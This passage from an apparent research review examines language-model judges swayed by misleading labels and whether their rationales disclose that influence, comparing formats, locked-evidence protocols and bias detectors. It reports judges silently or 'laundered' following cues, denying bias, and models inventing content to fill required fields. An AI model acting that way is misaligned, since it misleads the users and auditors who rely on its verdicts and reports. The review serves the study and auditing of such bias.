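Gupta and colleagues would settle the question with a positive control, adding a sentence about retraining to a few stored traces and checking whether the monitor flags them. They could also report how many traces were empty and how often the listed words occurred in traces written without a note. They report none of these checks.

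Even if the count of zero is correct, it would support a weaker claim than the headline. The count covers all the judgments, and the researchers didn't report how many verdicts the notes changed. The monitor would also have missed a paraphrase such as "a harsh rating could end this model", and the researchers didn't search the one-sentence reasons. Until someone repeats the count with a working control, it shouldn't be used as evidence for or against disclosure in traces.

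### The experiment nobody seems to have run

To measure how a fixed format affects disclosure, a researcher has to keep the judge, items and cue the same, change only the format, and count the disclosures among the verdicts that the cue changed. No preprint up to December 2026 appears to report such an experiment, though several come close.

Brown and colleagues kept Sonnet 4.6, the items and the expert note fixed, and added a checklist that made the judge cite an observation for each requirement before passing the work. The share of correct verdicts that the note overturned fell from 18% to 16%. This shows that changing what the judge must write can leave a bias almost intact, but they did not measure whether the checklist led the judge to admit the note's influence more often. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, 2026) compares judging protocols on the same texts and labels, but it measures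 how far explanations drift towards the labels, not whether they disclose them.

*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) uses nearly the design needed to compare faithfulness across formats, though for a different purpose. Three open-weight models, including Gemma 3 12B, answered 90 matched sets of survey prompts about housing. They gave a choice alone, a choice and then a brief explanation, or a brief explanation and then a choice. The order affected the choices, though not equally in all three models. The prompts contained no cue, so the study could not test whether the explanations disclosed a cue's influence.

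A direct test on judges needs to compare at least four formats. The judge should be an open-weight model whose reasoning trace can be switched on and off, such as one of the Qwen3 models, so that the same weights produce every answer and the researcher can read the whole trace.

| Format | Compare with | Effect measured |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict-first JSON, no trace | | reference condition |
| Reasons-first JSON, no trace | verdict-first JSON | order |
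| Free prose, reasons first, no trace | reasons-first JSON | notation |
| Free trace, then verdict-first JSON | verdict-first JSON without a trace | trace |

The prose prompt has to match the JSON prompt in content, order and length, as in Fan's control for mathematics. A fifth condition could then remove the length limit from the prose. In the condition with a trace, the researcher should count disclosures in the trace separately from those in the visible reason. Kraishan's experience also suggests recording how many tokens the judge used to reason, regardless of the limit in the prompt.

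The judge needs to evaluate each pair of answers once with each arrangement of the labels and once without labels. These runs show which rationale to read. Repeating the unlabelled run in every format shows how many verdicts change at random.

### How many verdicts the test needs

The number of changed verdicts limits what the test can detect. To distinguish a disclosure rate of $p_1$ in one format from $p_2$ in another, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, each format needs about

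$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

changed verdicts. For rates of 10% and 20%, this comes to 196, or about 200. If the cue changes 30% of verdicts, the researcher needs almost 700 pairs of answers to get that many, and if it changes 20%, 1,000 pairs. Correcting for the three comparisons in the table raises the requirement from 200 changed verdicts to about 260.

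A thousand pairs with four runs in each of four formats make 16,000 judgments, fewer than the 18,240 that Gupta and colleagues collected. But the number of pairs needed depends heavily on the cue. A cue that changed only 3% of verdicts would require more than 6,000 pairs. The label studies found much stronger cues, such as the date labels that shifted Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts on stories by 71 points, and a shift of that size would require fewer than 300 pairs.

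Detecting a large effect takes far less data. If a judge disclosed the cue in 10% of changed verdicts in JSON and 50% in free prose, about 20 changed verdicts in each format would probably reveal the difference. A researcher could therefore rule out the simplest version of the objection to the label studies, that the short JSON reason causes nearly all of the failures to disclose the cue, by rerunning 100 of the studies' pairs in free prose.

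These figures assume that the detector makes no mistakes. Zaman and Srivastava's detector found 31% of real disclosures and wrongly flagged 11% of other texts. With those error rates, true disclosure rates of 10% and 20% would appear as 13% and 15%. Having people read all the rationales for a few hundred changed verdicts would avoid this problem, and would be slow but feasible.

### When each format changes different verdicts

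The cue may change the judge's verdicts on different pairs in different formats. The disclosure rates then cover different sets of pairs, so comparing them can mislead even with a larger sample and the same judge, pairs and labels.

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of medical answers and 100 pairs of stories, all with date labels. When a date changes a medical verdict, the judge admits it 60% of the time, because a recent date seems a respectable reason. When a date changes a verdict on stories, it admits it 10% of the time. Both rates are the same in JSON and in prose. Free prose, however, makes the judge more resistant to dates when it compares stories. (The numbers are invented.)

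| | Verdict-first JSON | Free prose |
|---|---|---|
| Medical verdicts changed | 10 | 10 |
| Of these, disclosed | 6 | 6 |
| Story verdicts changed | 30 | 10 |
| Of these, disclosed | 3 | 1 |
| Disclosure rate | 22.5% | 35% |
| Changed without disclosure | 31 of 200 | 13 of 200 |

The overall disclosure rate rises from 22.5% to 35% with prose because prose reduces the bias on the kinds of answer where the judge disclosed it least often. The rate for each kind of answer stays the same, so the rise doesn't show that prose makes the judge more likely to disclose its bias.

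Formats seem to alter judgements enough to matter. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026), merely asking for JSON changed which answers models chose from a wide range of equally valid options, and enforcing the schema had little further effect. The most common answer usually stayed the same, so the request mainly made the models' choices more uniform. A change of format may likewise leave clear-cut verdicts intact but alter close ones, which are also the easiest for a cue to change.

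The format can also change how strongly a cue affects a model's answer. *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Language Models* (2026) placed a misleading answer in the prompt of multiple-choice questions. Models adopted it 72.4% of the time when the options had letters and 15.2% of the time when they didn't. But when the word "Reference" introduced the misleading answer, models adopted it 76.0% of the time even without letters. A format that seems to protect a judge from one cue may therefore not protect it from another.

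When judges write reasoning traces, the selection could make free reasoning look worse than it is. In Jayarao and colleagues' results, writing a trace protected the judge from the influence of author names on reasoning problems but not on difficult chat comparisons. The verdicts that a cue still changes when the judge writes a trace may therefore be mostly matters of taste. In the label studies, judges mentioned labels less often when comparing stories than when comparing factual answers. A trace could thus lower the overall disclosure rate even if the judge disclosed cues no less often for any particular kind of answer.

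One way to limit the problem is to compare disclosure on the same items, using only those where the cue changed the verdict in both formats. This leaves few items. If a cue changes 25% of verdicts in each format and the two sets overlap only by chance, only about 60 of 1,000 pairs remain. These will also tend to be the items on which the cue has the strongest effect.

The share of silent influence, in the last row of the table, is calculated over all items. In the example it falls from 15.5% to 6.5%, which correctly shows that a user of the prose judge would encounter fewer hidden influences. The researcher should report this share separately for each kind of item, along with the verdict shift and the disclosure rate.

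A researcher can also hold the verdict fixed by asking the judge for a verdict alone, with the labels in place, and saving the conversation. The researcher then continues one copy by asking for a brief reason in a JSON field, and another by asking for an explanation in free prose. Both explanations follow the same verdict, so any difference in disclosure must come from how the judge had to explain itself. This method covers only reasons given after the verdict, but so do the label studies, where it would help explain why judges don't mention the labels.

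## Requiring quoted evidence before a preference

A fixed format can also make a judge write more. The JSON object in the label studies had room for a verdict and one brief reason, but a developer could require the judge to quote evidence from both answers before it states a preference. If the verdict then has to follow from the quotations, a label should influence it less.

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal and colleagues tested a format like this on five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B. The judges compared pairs of summaries of the same document. Labels attributed one summary to an LLM and the other to a traditional extractive program, which copies sentences from the document.

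### Cue invariance and five label conditions

It is hard to establish everything that determined a verdict, so Tapwal and colleagues tested a weaker property, which they call cue invariance. A judge is cue-invariant if changing the labels, while the texts stay the same, changes neither its verdicts nor the measurable properties of its rationales. Let $r$ be the verdict, $e$ the rationale, $X$ the texts and $C$ the labels or other cues. Let $\phi(e)$ be a measurable property of the rationale, such as whether it mentions who wrote a summary. The two requirements are

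$$\Pr(r \mid X, C) = \Pr(r \mid X)$$

and

$$\mathbb{E}[\phi(e) \mid X, C] = \mathbb{E}[\phi(e) \mid X].$$

A judge that fails the first requirement has a contextual bias, and one that fails the second writes different rationales when the labels change, even if its verdicts stay the same. Meeting both requirements doesn't make a judge accurate, since a judge that always answers "Tie" and gives the same reason would meet them.

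The researchers varied the labels in five ways:

| Condition | What the judge sees |
|---|---|
| Hidden | No labels |
| True | The original labels |
| Swapped | The two labels exchanged |
| Placebo | Credible-looking badges that carry no information |
| Corrected afterwards | Swapped labels first, then the true ones after the verdict |

In most comparisons, the same LLM had written both summaries, so one of the labels was false even in the "true" condition. The summaries in these pairs were paraphrases of each other, so neither was better. Two people independently checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 ties and the other 92.

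### Three protocols

In the first protocol, the judge reads the document and both summaries, then returns JSON with the verdict followed by a rationale of two to four sentences.

The second adds a sentence naming four criteria: accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. Tapwal and colleagues call this structured chain-of-thought and describe it as producing notes and scores before the verdict. However, the template they print includes neither, and it still puts the verdict field first. A judge that followed this template chose a winner before writing anything about the criteria. The results therefore show the effect of naming criteria in the prompt rather than of reasoning through them.

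The third protocol, Proof-Before-Preference, has three steps:

1. The judge writes a note on each summary for each criterion and supports it with exact quotations from the document or the summaries. It may not give scores or a verdict.
2. The protocol locks the notes so that the judge can't edit them. Using only these notes, the judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion.
3. The judge combines the scores, ranks the summaries and justifies the ranking in one sentence that refers to the notes.

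If $N_{i,c}$ is the locked note on summary $i$ for criterion $c$, and $w_c$ is the weight of that criterion, the total for the summary is

$$S_i = \sum_c w_c\, f_c(N_{i,c}),$$

where $f_c$ turns a note into a score. The labels don't appear in this formula, but they can still affect the notes. The printed prompt shows the judge the document, both summaries and their labels along with the instructions for all three steps. A judge that favours LLM writing could quote the best sentence from the summary with the LLM label and the clumsiest sentence from the other. Locking the notes would then preserve the bias.

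### How the labels changed the verdicts

The table gives Gemma-2-9B's verdicts on 1,000 pairs. Each cell shows how often it chose summary 1, called a tie and chose summary 2.

| Labels | Direct verdict | Criteria named | Notes locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 540 / 0 / 460 | 97 / 840 / 63 | 34 / 937 / 29 |
| True | 1,000 / 0 / 0 | 680 / 215 / 105 | 39 / 925 / 36 |
| Swapped | 800 / 0 / 200 | 683 / 210 / 107 | 39 / 923 / 38 |
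| Placebo | 960 / 0 / 40 | 540 / 240 / 220 | 39 / 928 / 33 |

The direct protocol is a poor baseline because none of the five judges ever called a tie under it. Its printed template allows ties and differs from the second template by only one sentence, yet Tapwal and colleagues write that these judges could not abstain. Perhaps the actual prompt, or the script that read the replies, ruled ties out. A judge that has to choose between two equally good summaries has little to go on except their labels and order, so its shift probably overstates how much labels would affect an ordinary judge.

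Comparing the other two protocols is more informative because both produced ties. When the true labels appeared, the share of ties under the criteria protocol fell by 61 to 63 percentage points in all five models, and most of the former ties became verdicts for summary 1, the one with the LLM label. With locked notes, the share of ties never fell by more than 1.3 points. This is the study's best evidence that requiring evidence first can reduce a contextual bias. Changes in opposite directions on individual pairs could still cancel out in these totals.

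The results for swapped labels are harder to interpret. If the labels had changed places and the judges had followed them, the judges should have chosen summary 2 more often. Instead, under the criteria protocol, Gemma chose summary 1 almost as often as it had with the true labels. Tapwal and colleagues' metric counts a move towards summary 2 as following the swapped labels, but they describe summary 1 as the favoured one when they discuss the raw counts. If the labels did change places, their presence pushed the judges towards summary 1 regardless of which label it carried. If they didn't, this condition hardly differed from the one with true labels. The labels clearly affected the verdicts, but the study doesn't establish that these judges prefer text attributed to an LLM.

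### Verdicts revised after a correction

In the fifth condition, the judge gave a verdict with swapped labels, then received the true labels and judged again. The table shows how often it changed its verdict.

| Protocol | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Zephyr-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 85% | 78% | 76% | 83% | 82% |
| Criteria named | 80% | 80% | 76% | 82% | 80% |
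| Notes locked | 22% | 5% | 8% | 18% | 15% |

The study gives no confidence intervals, but if each rate comes from about 1,000 pairs, sampling error is at most about 3 points either way, far less than the gap between the locked protocol and the other two. It is less certain how well the result would carry over to other prompts, because the study used only one wording of each prompt and one run.

It is also unclear what the revisions measure. Under the direct protocol, Mistral and Zephyr chose summary 1 in every comparison, whether they saw swapped labels or the true ones from the start. If the correction had only replaced one set of labels with the other, their verdicts should have stayed the same, but Mistral changed 76% of its verdicts and Zephyr changed 82%. Assuming the correction test used the same pairs, the judges seem to have changed their verdicts because they were told that earlier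 information was wrong, regardless of what the new labels were. A useful control would be to tell the judge that the first labels were correct and ask for its verdict again.

Locked notes might protect a judge from this pressure by giving it written evidence to return to. A judge that has called a tie may also have less reason to revise. But Gemma revised 22% of its verdicts, and only 7.7% of the verdicts it gave with swapped labels had named a winner, so at least 14% of all its verdicts were ties that it later abandoned.

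### Padded and overconfident summaries

Tapwal and colleagues also altered one summary in each pair, either padding it with redundant text or making it sound more confident without changing its facts. These changes test whether a protocol keeps superficial features from influencing the judge, but they are not contextual cues because they alter the graded text.

Under the criteria protocol, padding moved 9% to 14% of verdicts towards the altered summary, and a confident tone moved 8% to 14%. The shifts were 4% to 11% in both tests under the direct protocol, and at most 2% with locked notes. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that an assertive tone earns too much credit on criteria such as fluency. Padding may similarly look like completeness. A list of criteria can therefore give a judge plausible reasons to reward padding or a confident tone, especially if the judge doesn't have to quote evidence.

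The study's main measure makes the criteria protocol look much worse than these shifts suggest. It divides the increase in verdicts for the favoured summary by the sum of all increases:

$$\text{anchoring} = \frac{\text{increase for the favoured summary}}{\text{increases for the favoured summary, the other summary and ties}}.$$

For padding, the ratio is 0.90 to 0.97 under the criteria protocol and 0.35 to 0.70 under the direct protocol. But the ratio measures only the direction of a shift, not its size. With true labels and locked notes, Qwen scored 0.77, although summary 1 gained only 1 percentage point and summary 2 gained 0.3. A better guide is the sizes of the shifts, which overlap for the first two protocols.

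### Did the rationales change too?

To test the second requirement of cue invariance, the researchers converted each rationale into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning. They compared rationales with and without labels, using only pairs on which the verdict had stayed the same. If $\cos(x, y)$ is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, their distance is

$$\delta(x, y) = \frac{1 - \cos(x, y)}{2}.$$

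Distance ranges from 0 for identical embeddings to 1 for opposite ones. When labels appeared, the reported averages were about 0.75 to 0.81, which would require cosine similarities of −0.5 or below. That is implausible for two explanations of the same verdict on the same texts. In the padding and confidence tests, distances were only 0.08 to 0.28. The higher figures may be the share of rationales that changed by more than some threshold, a measure that Tapwal and colleagues also define. They aren't good evidence that judges completely rewrote their reasons.

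A second measure checks whether a rationale's embedding is closer to a description of the favoured label or of the other one. Mistral's rationales were closer to the favoured label about 43% of the time, the highest rate of the five models. A rationale unrelated to either label could be closer to either description. The study reports no rate for rationales written without labels, and neither measure gives a disclosure rate.

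### When the notes replace the answers

The pairs in Tapwal and colleagues' main tests were nearly equal, so a protocol that produces many ties does well on them. Singh (2026), in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, tested locked notes on pairs for which people had a clear preference. The judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 with reasoning switched on, evaluated 1,500 pairs of answers in both orders, for 24,000 judgments in total. In the locked protocols, the final call received only the notes. The table shows agreement with the human preferences.

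| Protocol | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparison | 75.3% | 75.8% |
| Evidence and verdict in one reply | 76.0% | 75.6% |
| Notes on both answers, locked | 71.7% | 70.0% |
| Separate notes on each answer, locked | 67.3% | 69.2% |

Asking for quoted evidence in the same reply as the verdict did no measurable harm. Locking the notes and withholding the answers reduced agreement by 4.3 and 5.6 points compared with the one-reply format. It also increased the share of verdicts that changed when the order of the answers was reversed, by 9.5 and 8.0 points. All four differences are statistically significant. The locked protocol also used more output tokens, averaging 4,183 per judgment with Claude, compared with 1,864 for evidence and verdict in one reply.

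Singh suggests that the notes leave out distinctions that the final call can't recover. That is plausible, but the locked protocol also adds a second call, so the experiment can't isolate the cause. Ties may also explain some of the loss. Singh allowed them but used only pairs with a human-preferred answer, so every tie counted as an error, and the study doesn't report how often each protocol produced ties. But more ties alone would not make verdicts more dependent on order.

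A judge can analyse each answer separately and still see both answers when it compares them. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) had judges analyse each answer on its own and then use both analyses in an ordinary comparison. On 319 pairs where the worse answer was superficially appealing, accuracy rose from 36% to 54% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 68% to 78% for GPT-4o-mini, while GPT-4o stayed at 86%. When the judges wrote both analyses with the two answers in view, the smaller models gained less than 2 points. On the more ordinary questions in MT-Bench, separate analyses brought no consistent benefit, and GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 67% to 64%.

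Software can also check that the quotations are real. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents RULERS, a system for scoring essays and summaries that fixes the rubric in advance and mechanically checks the evidence a judge cites against the text. Without the evidence step, GPT-4o-mini's agreement with human scores was lower on all four datasets, by 0.02 to 0.05 on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect agreement. These drops are small compared with their standard errors, so the main benefit of checked quotations is probably that people can audit them. Such a check would catch an invented quotation but would miss a misleading selection of real ones.

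### Overruling the evidence on record

A judge's verdict can go against good evidence in its own explanation. Jeong and colleagues read 100 explanations that ended in wrong verdicts and found that 64 accurately described the weaknesses of the worse answer.

Newer models do this too. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, asked four judges to check claims against a set of evidence. On 150 claims with conflicting evidence, the judges often chose "supported" or "refuted" instead of the correct verdict, "conflicting". In a second version, the judge first listed the evidence on each side, without being asked for a verdict. It then received the claim, the evidence and its own list in a fresh call.

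Listing the evidence reduced one-sided verdicts from 44 to 27 for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 45 to 33 for Claude Sonnet 5. The open-weight gpt-oss-120b also improved, but Mistral Small 4 did not. But listing also led GPT-5.6 Terra to wrongly mark 11 more one-sided claims as conflicting. GPT-5.6 Terra had listed evidence for the other side in 18 of its 27 remaining one-sided verdicts, and Claude Sonnet 5 had done so in 23 of its 33.

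Xu's experiment included no misleading label, so these verdicts do not measure contextual bias, but they show that a format can expose a questionable verdict without preventing it. A script could flag every one-sided verdict that has evidence listed against it.

### Reducing a bias and revealing it

A format reduces a bias if the cue changes fewer verdicts, and reveals it if the record helps a reader see that the cue changed a verdict. Marioriyad and colleagues conclude in *The Judge Who Never Admits* that judges need both. But in *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad and colleagues expect a faithful judge to have a low verdict shift and a high rate of acknowledging cues, which makes sense only if the rate counts only the verdicts that the cue changed.

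Cue invariance has a related problem. Suppose the judge of the salt answers follows the date labels. If it writes that it chose Response 1 because of its date, its rationale depends on the labels and fails the second requirement, so honest disclosure counts as a second failure. If it always praises clarity and never mentions dates, it can pass that requirement while hiding the bias an auditor is looking for. Cue invariance is a sensible goal for an unbiased judge, but it can't show whether a biased one is open about its bias.

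Locked notes might still reveal a bias indirectly. Suppose the judge notes that Response 2 correctly adds that salt fails in severe cold, and notes no advantage for Response 1. It then gives both responses the same score for completeness and prefers Response 1. An auditor can see that the verdict doesn't follow from the notes, but can't see that the date caused it. If the date had instead led the judge to leave that point out of its notes, the record would look consistent and the bias would be harder to find.

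Asking for evidence doesn't always reduce deference to a cue by much. Brown and colleagues' evidence checklist hardly changed how often the false expert note overturned Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts, but a one-line warning that earlier reviews might be unreliable lowered the share from 18% to 5%. The warning also reduced the share of Sonnet's initially wrong verdicts that the expert note corrected, from 30% to 12%. Brown and colleagues wrote the warning knowing what kind of cue they would use, so it may work less well against other kinds. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports a test of remedies for only one combination of model and task, in which neither an explicit warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the influence of an earlier score.

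Brown and colleagues didn't measure how either remedy affected disclosure, which could change their ranking. To illustrate with invented admission rates, suppose Sonnet admitted deferring to the expert in 60% of the verdicts that the note overturned. The note would then overturn 7.2% of correct verdicts without Sonnet admitting its influence. If the warning cut the total to 5% but stopped Sonnet from ever admitting the influence, the undisclosed share would be 5%. If the checklist left the total at 16% but raised the admission rate to 80%, the undisclosed share would be 3.2%. The checklist would then be better for a developer who reads the rationales and discards the affected verdicts, while the warning would be better for one whose script reads only the verdict field.

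## Separating reasoning from formatting and auditing for bias

A language model judge can reason in ordinary prose first and then fill in a structured record. A script can take the verdict from the record, and an auditor can read the reasons in the prose. Researchers have tested this mainly as a way to recover accuracy lost to structured formats.

### Reasoning first, formatting later

In two-pass generation, only the second call mentions the format. With a reasoning trace, a single prompt specifies the format, but the model writes its trace before the record. Lee and colleagues tested both methods on six open-weight models, in 72 combinations of model, task and format, and compared the results with a single formatted reply written without a trace.

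| Result | Two-pass generation | Reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in accuracy | +6.8 points | +9.2 points |
| Significantly better | 42 of 72 | 43 of 72 |
| Significantly worse | 2 of 72 | 11 of 72 |
| Better on competition mathematics | 19 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Better on graduate-level science | 10 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| Better on logic puzzles | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

The figures for traces mix two effects, because a trace also made most of the models more accurate in free prose. When both followed a trace, formatted replies ranged from 3 points worse to 8 points better than free prose, depending on the model and task, so little of the accuracy loss from formatting remained. Eight of the 11 losses were on logic puzzles, where the two Olmo 3 models did worse with a trace even in free prose, so the format probably didn't cause most of them.

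Two-pass replies were often more accurate than free prose, by up to 8 points. Copying an answer in a second call would not make it more accurate, but Lee and colleagues' second prompt included the task again, so the model may have corrected some mistakes. Or the scoring script may have found answers more easily in a record than in prose.

The second call can also make a correct answer wrong. Qwen3-8B solved 63% of the logic puzzles in free prose. When it then converted its solutions to LaTeX using a formal grammar but no examples, accuracy fell to 27%. With examples instead of the grammar, accuracy was 68%. Converting to JSON caused no such loss, and a judge's record is simple. Even so, the second call should receive only the judge's first reply, without the graded answers or their labels. Otherwise it may reach a new verdict, which the labels could also affect.

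Fan tested a version that needs only one call. The prompt told the model to think in ordinary prose in a first phase and to write JSON in a second. Fan measured how much of the lost accuracy this recovered:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy with delayed JSON} - \text{accuracy with JSON throughout}}{\text{accuracy in free prose} - \text{accuracy with JSON throughout}}.$$

On hard competition problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 54.3% with JSON throughout, 82.0% with delayed JSON and 89.0% in free prose, so delaying the JSON closed about 80% of the gap between JSON throughout and free prose. GPT-4o-mini scored 37.4%, 56.7% and 59.6% in the same three formats, closing 87% of the gap. GPT-4o did better with delayed JSON than in free prose, perhaps because the two phases gave it a useful plan.

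The delay may not explain all of the improvement. The delayed prompt was 522 characters long and the long JSON prompt was 1,774, so the delayed prompt can't have specified the record in the same detail. With a short schema and no delay, Haiku scored 90.3% and GPT-4o-mini 58.3%, at least as high as their scores with the delayed prompt. A developer whose judge loses accuracy under a long schema should try shortening the schema first.

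Neither study included a misleading label, so neither measured whether judges disclose a label's influence. A label can sway a judge that never mentions it, so recovered accuracy does not show that disclosure has recovered too.

### Why the first reply is worth keeping

Suppose the judge of the salt answers writes in its first reply that it would trust the recent answer more. The second call has to fill a field with one brief reason why Response 1 is better. It might write "Explains the mechanism correctly", which omits the date even though the judge had disclosed it. If the first reply discloses the label in 60% of the verdicts that the label changed, and the second call keeps a quarter of those disclosures, an auditor who reads only the records will find a disclosure rate of 15%.

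Nobody appears to have measured this loss in judges. The nearest evidence compares the traces of reasoning models with their visible answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) sorts 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. When the hint revealed the answer key, words related to it appeared in the trace but not in the answer in 62.7% of cases. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this happened in 38.7% of cases, and in another 58.8% such words appeared in both. How often the answer omits the hint seems to depend on the type of hint, and models may mention an expert's opinion more often because it sounds like a respectable reason. These figures come from keyword matches, and a visible answer is not a conversion of the trace.

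In the simplest fix, the second call returns only the number of the better response, and a script copies the first reply into the record word for word. Storing 1,000 replies of 300 tokens each takes little more than a megabyte. Two-pass generation is also easier to audit than closed models with hidden traces, because the first reply is visible output that the auditor can read in full.

*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) provides a useful scheme for reading the stored text. In that study, GPT-4.1 read each text sentence by sentence and marked the planted information as omitted, acknowledged, or "laundered", meaning that the model being tested used it without saying that it came from the prompt. A judge launders a date, for example, when it praises "the more up-to-date explanation" although only the label was up to date. The study's reported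 figure combines laundered and acknowledged cases, but an auditor of judges should report them separately, because a reader would mistake a laundered remark for a comment on the explanation's content.

### Asking the judge what influenced it

Developers could also add a field for the judge to list which parts of the context influenced its verdict. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested a similar instruction on 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models answered multiple-choice questions containing hints that pointed to wrong options. When asked only to think step by step, they mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised this only to 21.8%. When instructed to check for hints and state whether they would follow or ignore them, they mentioned the hint in 100% of trials, though the rate was 85% to 90%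 in a later experiment with more kinds of hint.

The same instruction produced apparent reports of hints in 150 of 220 trials that contained none. Mehta takes this 68.2% as a false positive rate, but the detector searched for keywords that included "hint" and "notice", so a model that correctly wrote "I notice no hints" would have counted as reporting one. Some of the 150 reports may be false, but we can't tell from the study how many. The 100% figure has the same weakness.

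More worryingly, in a separate experiment, accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7% under the instruction, and the share of answers that followed the hint rose from 29.5% to 53.2%. Mehta did not use matched questions across conditions, so harder questions may explain part of this. The instruction's wording may explain more, since it presented following a hint as an acceptable choice. A field for reporting influences should not suggest that the judge may act on them, and it should come after the verdict if the developer wants to be sure that the field can't affect the verdict.

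A judge may also report a cue accurately but be wrong about its effect. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) gave five families of models forced choices, such as which of two groups to save, and added sentences favouring one option. Some of these sentences backfired, making the model choose the other option more often. The researchers then asked the models whether the prompt contained an attempt to influence the decision and whether it had succeeded. In 78% of trials from conditions with a significant backfire, the model identified the sentence but denied that it had affected the choice.

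Many of those denials could be true. A sentence that moves the choice rate by 15 points leaves most individual choices unchanged, and the 78% covers all the sampled trials in those conditions, not only the ones where the choice changed. DeepSeek V3.2, by contrast, reported an effect in 92% of its backfire trials in the group-saving task, though there were few of them.

Asking a judge about its biases in the abstract works even less well. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' direct predictions of their own behaviour had an average correlation of only 0.04 with what they did, and the models almost always denied being sycophantic. A questionnaire given to a judge before deployment therefore can't replace testing it on real items.

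### When a field must contain something

A required field can produce false admissions as well as true ones. *PhantomFill* (2026) asked models to fill in records about support tickets whose text was missing. GPT-5.5 invented the content in all 20 trials when the schema required a value and offered no way to decline. It invented nothing when it answered in free text or when the schema allowed a value for missing information. Under the strict schema, the Claude Haiku and Sonnet models refused in prose every time, and the Opus model returned a JSON record of its own design that reported insufficient data. But Sonnet's good behaviour did not carry over to another schema, where it made up the mood of an online discussion in 90% of trials.

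If a judge's influence field allows only "date", "author" or "popularity", a judge influenced by none of these must either name one falsely or break the format. Adding a "none identified" option fixes this, but a biased judge can then easily deny its bias by choosing that option.

Models also differ in how often they admit to flaws. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B admitted to four traits that nobody had trained into it, such as inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on 0% to 2.5%.

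False admissions can easily outnumber true ones when most verdicts are unaffected. Suppose a label changes 150 of 1,000 verdicts and the judge admits this in 80% of them, giving 120 true admissions. If it also makes false admissions in 20% of the other 850 cases, that adds 170 false admissions, and only 41% of all admissions are true. At a false rate of 2%, there are 17 false admissions, and 88% of all admissions are true. (These rates are invented, but both false rates fall within the range just described.) A developer can estimate the false rate by running the same prompt without labels, where any admission about a label must be false.

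### Separate detectors and self-checks

Another approach is to check a verdict for bias after the judge has given it. Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, trained a separate model to do this. It reads the question, the answers and the judge's verdict, writes an analysis, and decides whether the verdict is biased. If so, the judge reads the analysis and reconsiders, and the cycle can repeat.

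To make training data, the researchers ran judges on matched pairs of items, one neutral and one altered to induce bias. A verdict counted as biased if the judge was right on the neutral item and wrong on the altered one. They fine-tuned detectors of four sizes on about 1,670 analyses written by a stronger reasoning model. The 8-billion-parameter detector raised the accuracy of eight judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by an average of 18.5 points. It raised consistency, the share of items that a judge got right in both versions, by 10.9 points.

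Most of the accuracy gain came from one test, in which the correct answer was a bare number and the wrong one came with a long solution. Accuracy on that test rose by 37.2 points. It rose by 9.9 points on the test with the study's only contextual cue, a remark that 90% of people preferred the worse answer.

The detector is not given the verdict the judge would have reached without the remark, so it has to guess. In one printed example, it notes that the judge is GPT-4o-mini and reasons that smaller models rely more on outside opinion. That may be a good guess, but it relies on a generalisation about small models rather than evidence about this verdict. Even the largest detector classified only 83% of test cases correctly, on a set where half the verdicts were biased.

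Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, asked whether a judge could do the detector's job. The judge first gave a verdict with no explanation. A second call asked the same model to check that verdict for a named bias, and a third asked it to reconsider. They tested seven biases with 500 items each and compared the self-check with a warning in the original prompt and with Yang and colleagues' detector. The table gives accuracy for the popularity remark and for invented academic citations added to wrong answers. (Only the remark is a contextual cue.)

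| Test and judge | Ordinary prompt | Warning first | Self-check | Separate detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity, Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.4% | 96.8% | 97.4% | 96.4% |
| Popularity, gpt-oss-120b | 88.4% | 89.0% | 92.8% | 91.4% |
| Popularity, Gemma 4 26B | 90.2% | 95.8% | 96.2% | 92.6% |
| Citations, Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% | 81.2% |
| Citations, gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% | 77.6% |
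| Citations, Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% | 61.8% |

The self-check improved results in 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias, by up to 15 points. The detector did worse than the ordinary prompt in five of nine combinations involving biases it had not been trained on.

On invented citations, the warning worked better than the self-check for every judge. Of Claude's 106 initial errors, the self-check corrected 28 and the warning 62. When the self-check failed, Claude had typically identified a citation as false but still judged the verdict unbiased because the answer was at least relevant to the question. The self-check's instruction to answer "no" in ambiguous cases must also have contributed.

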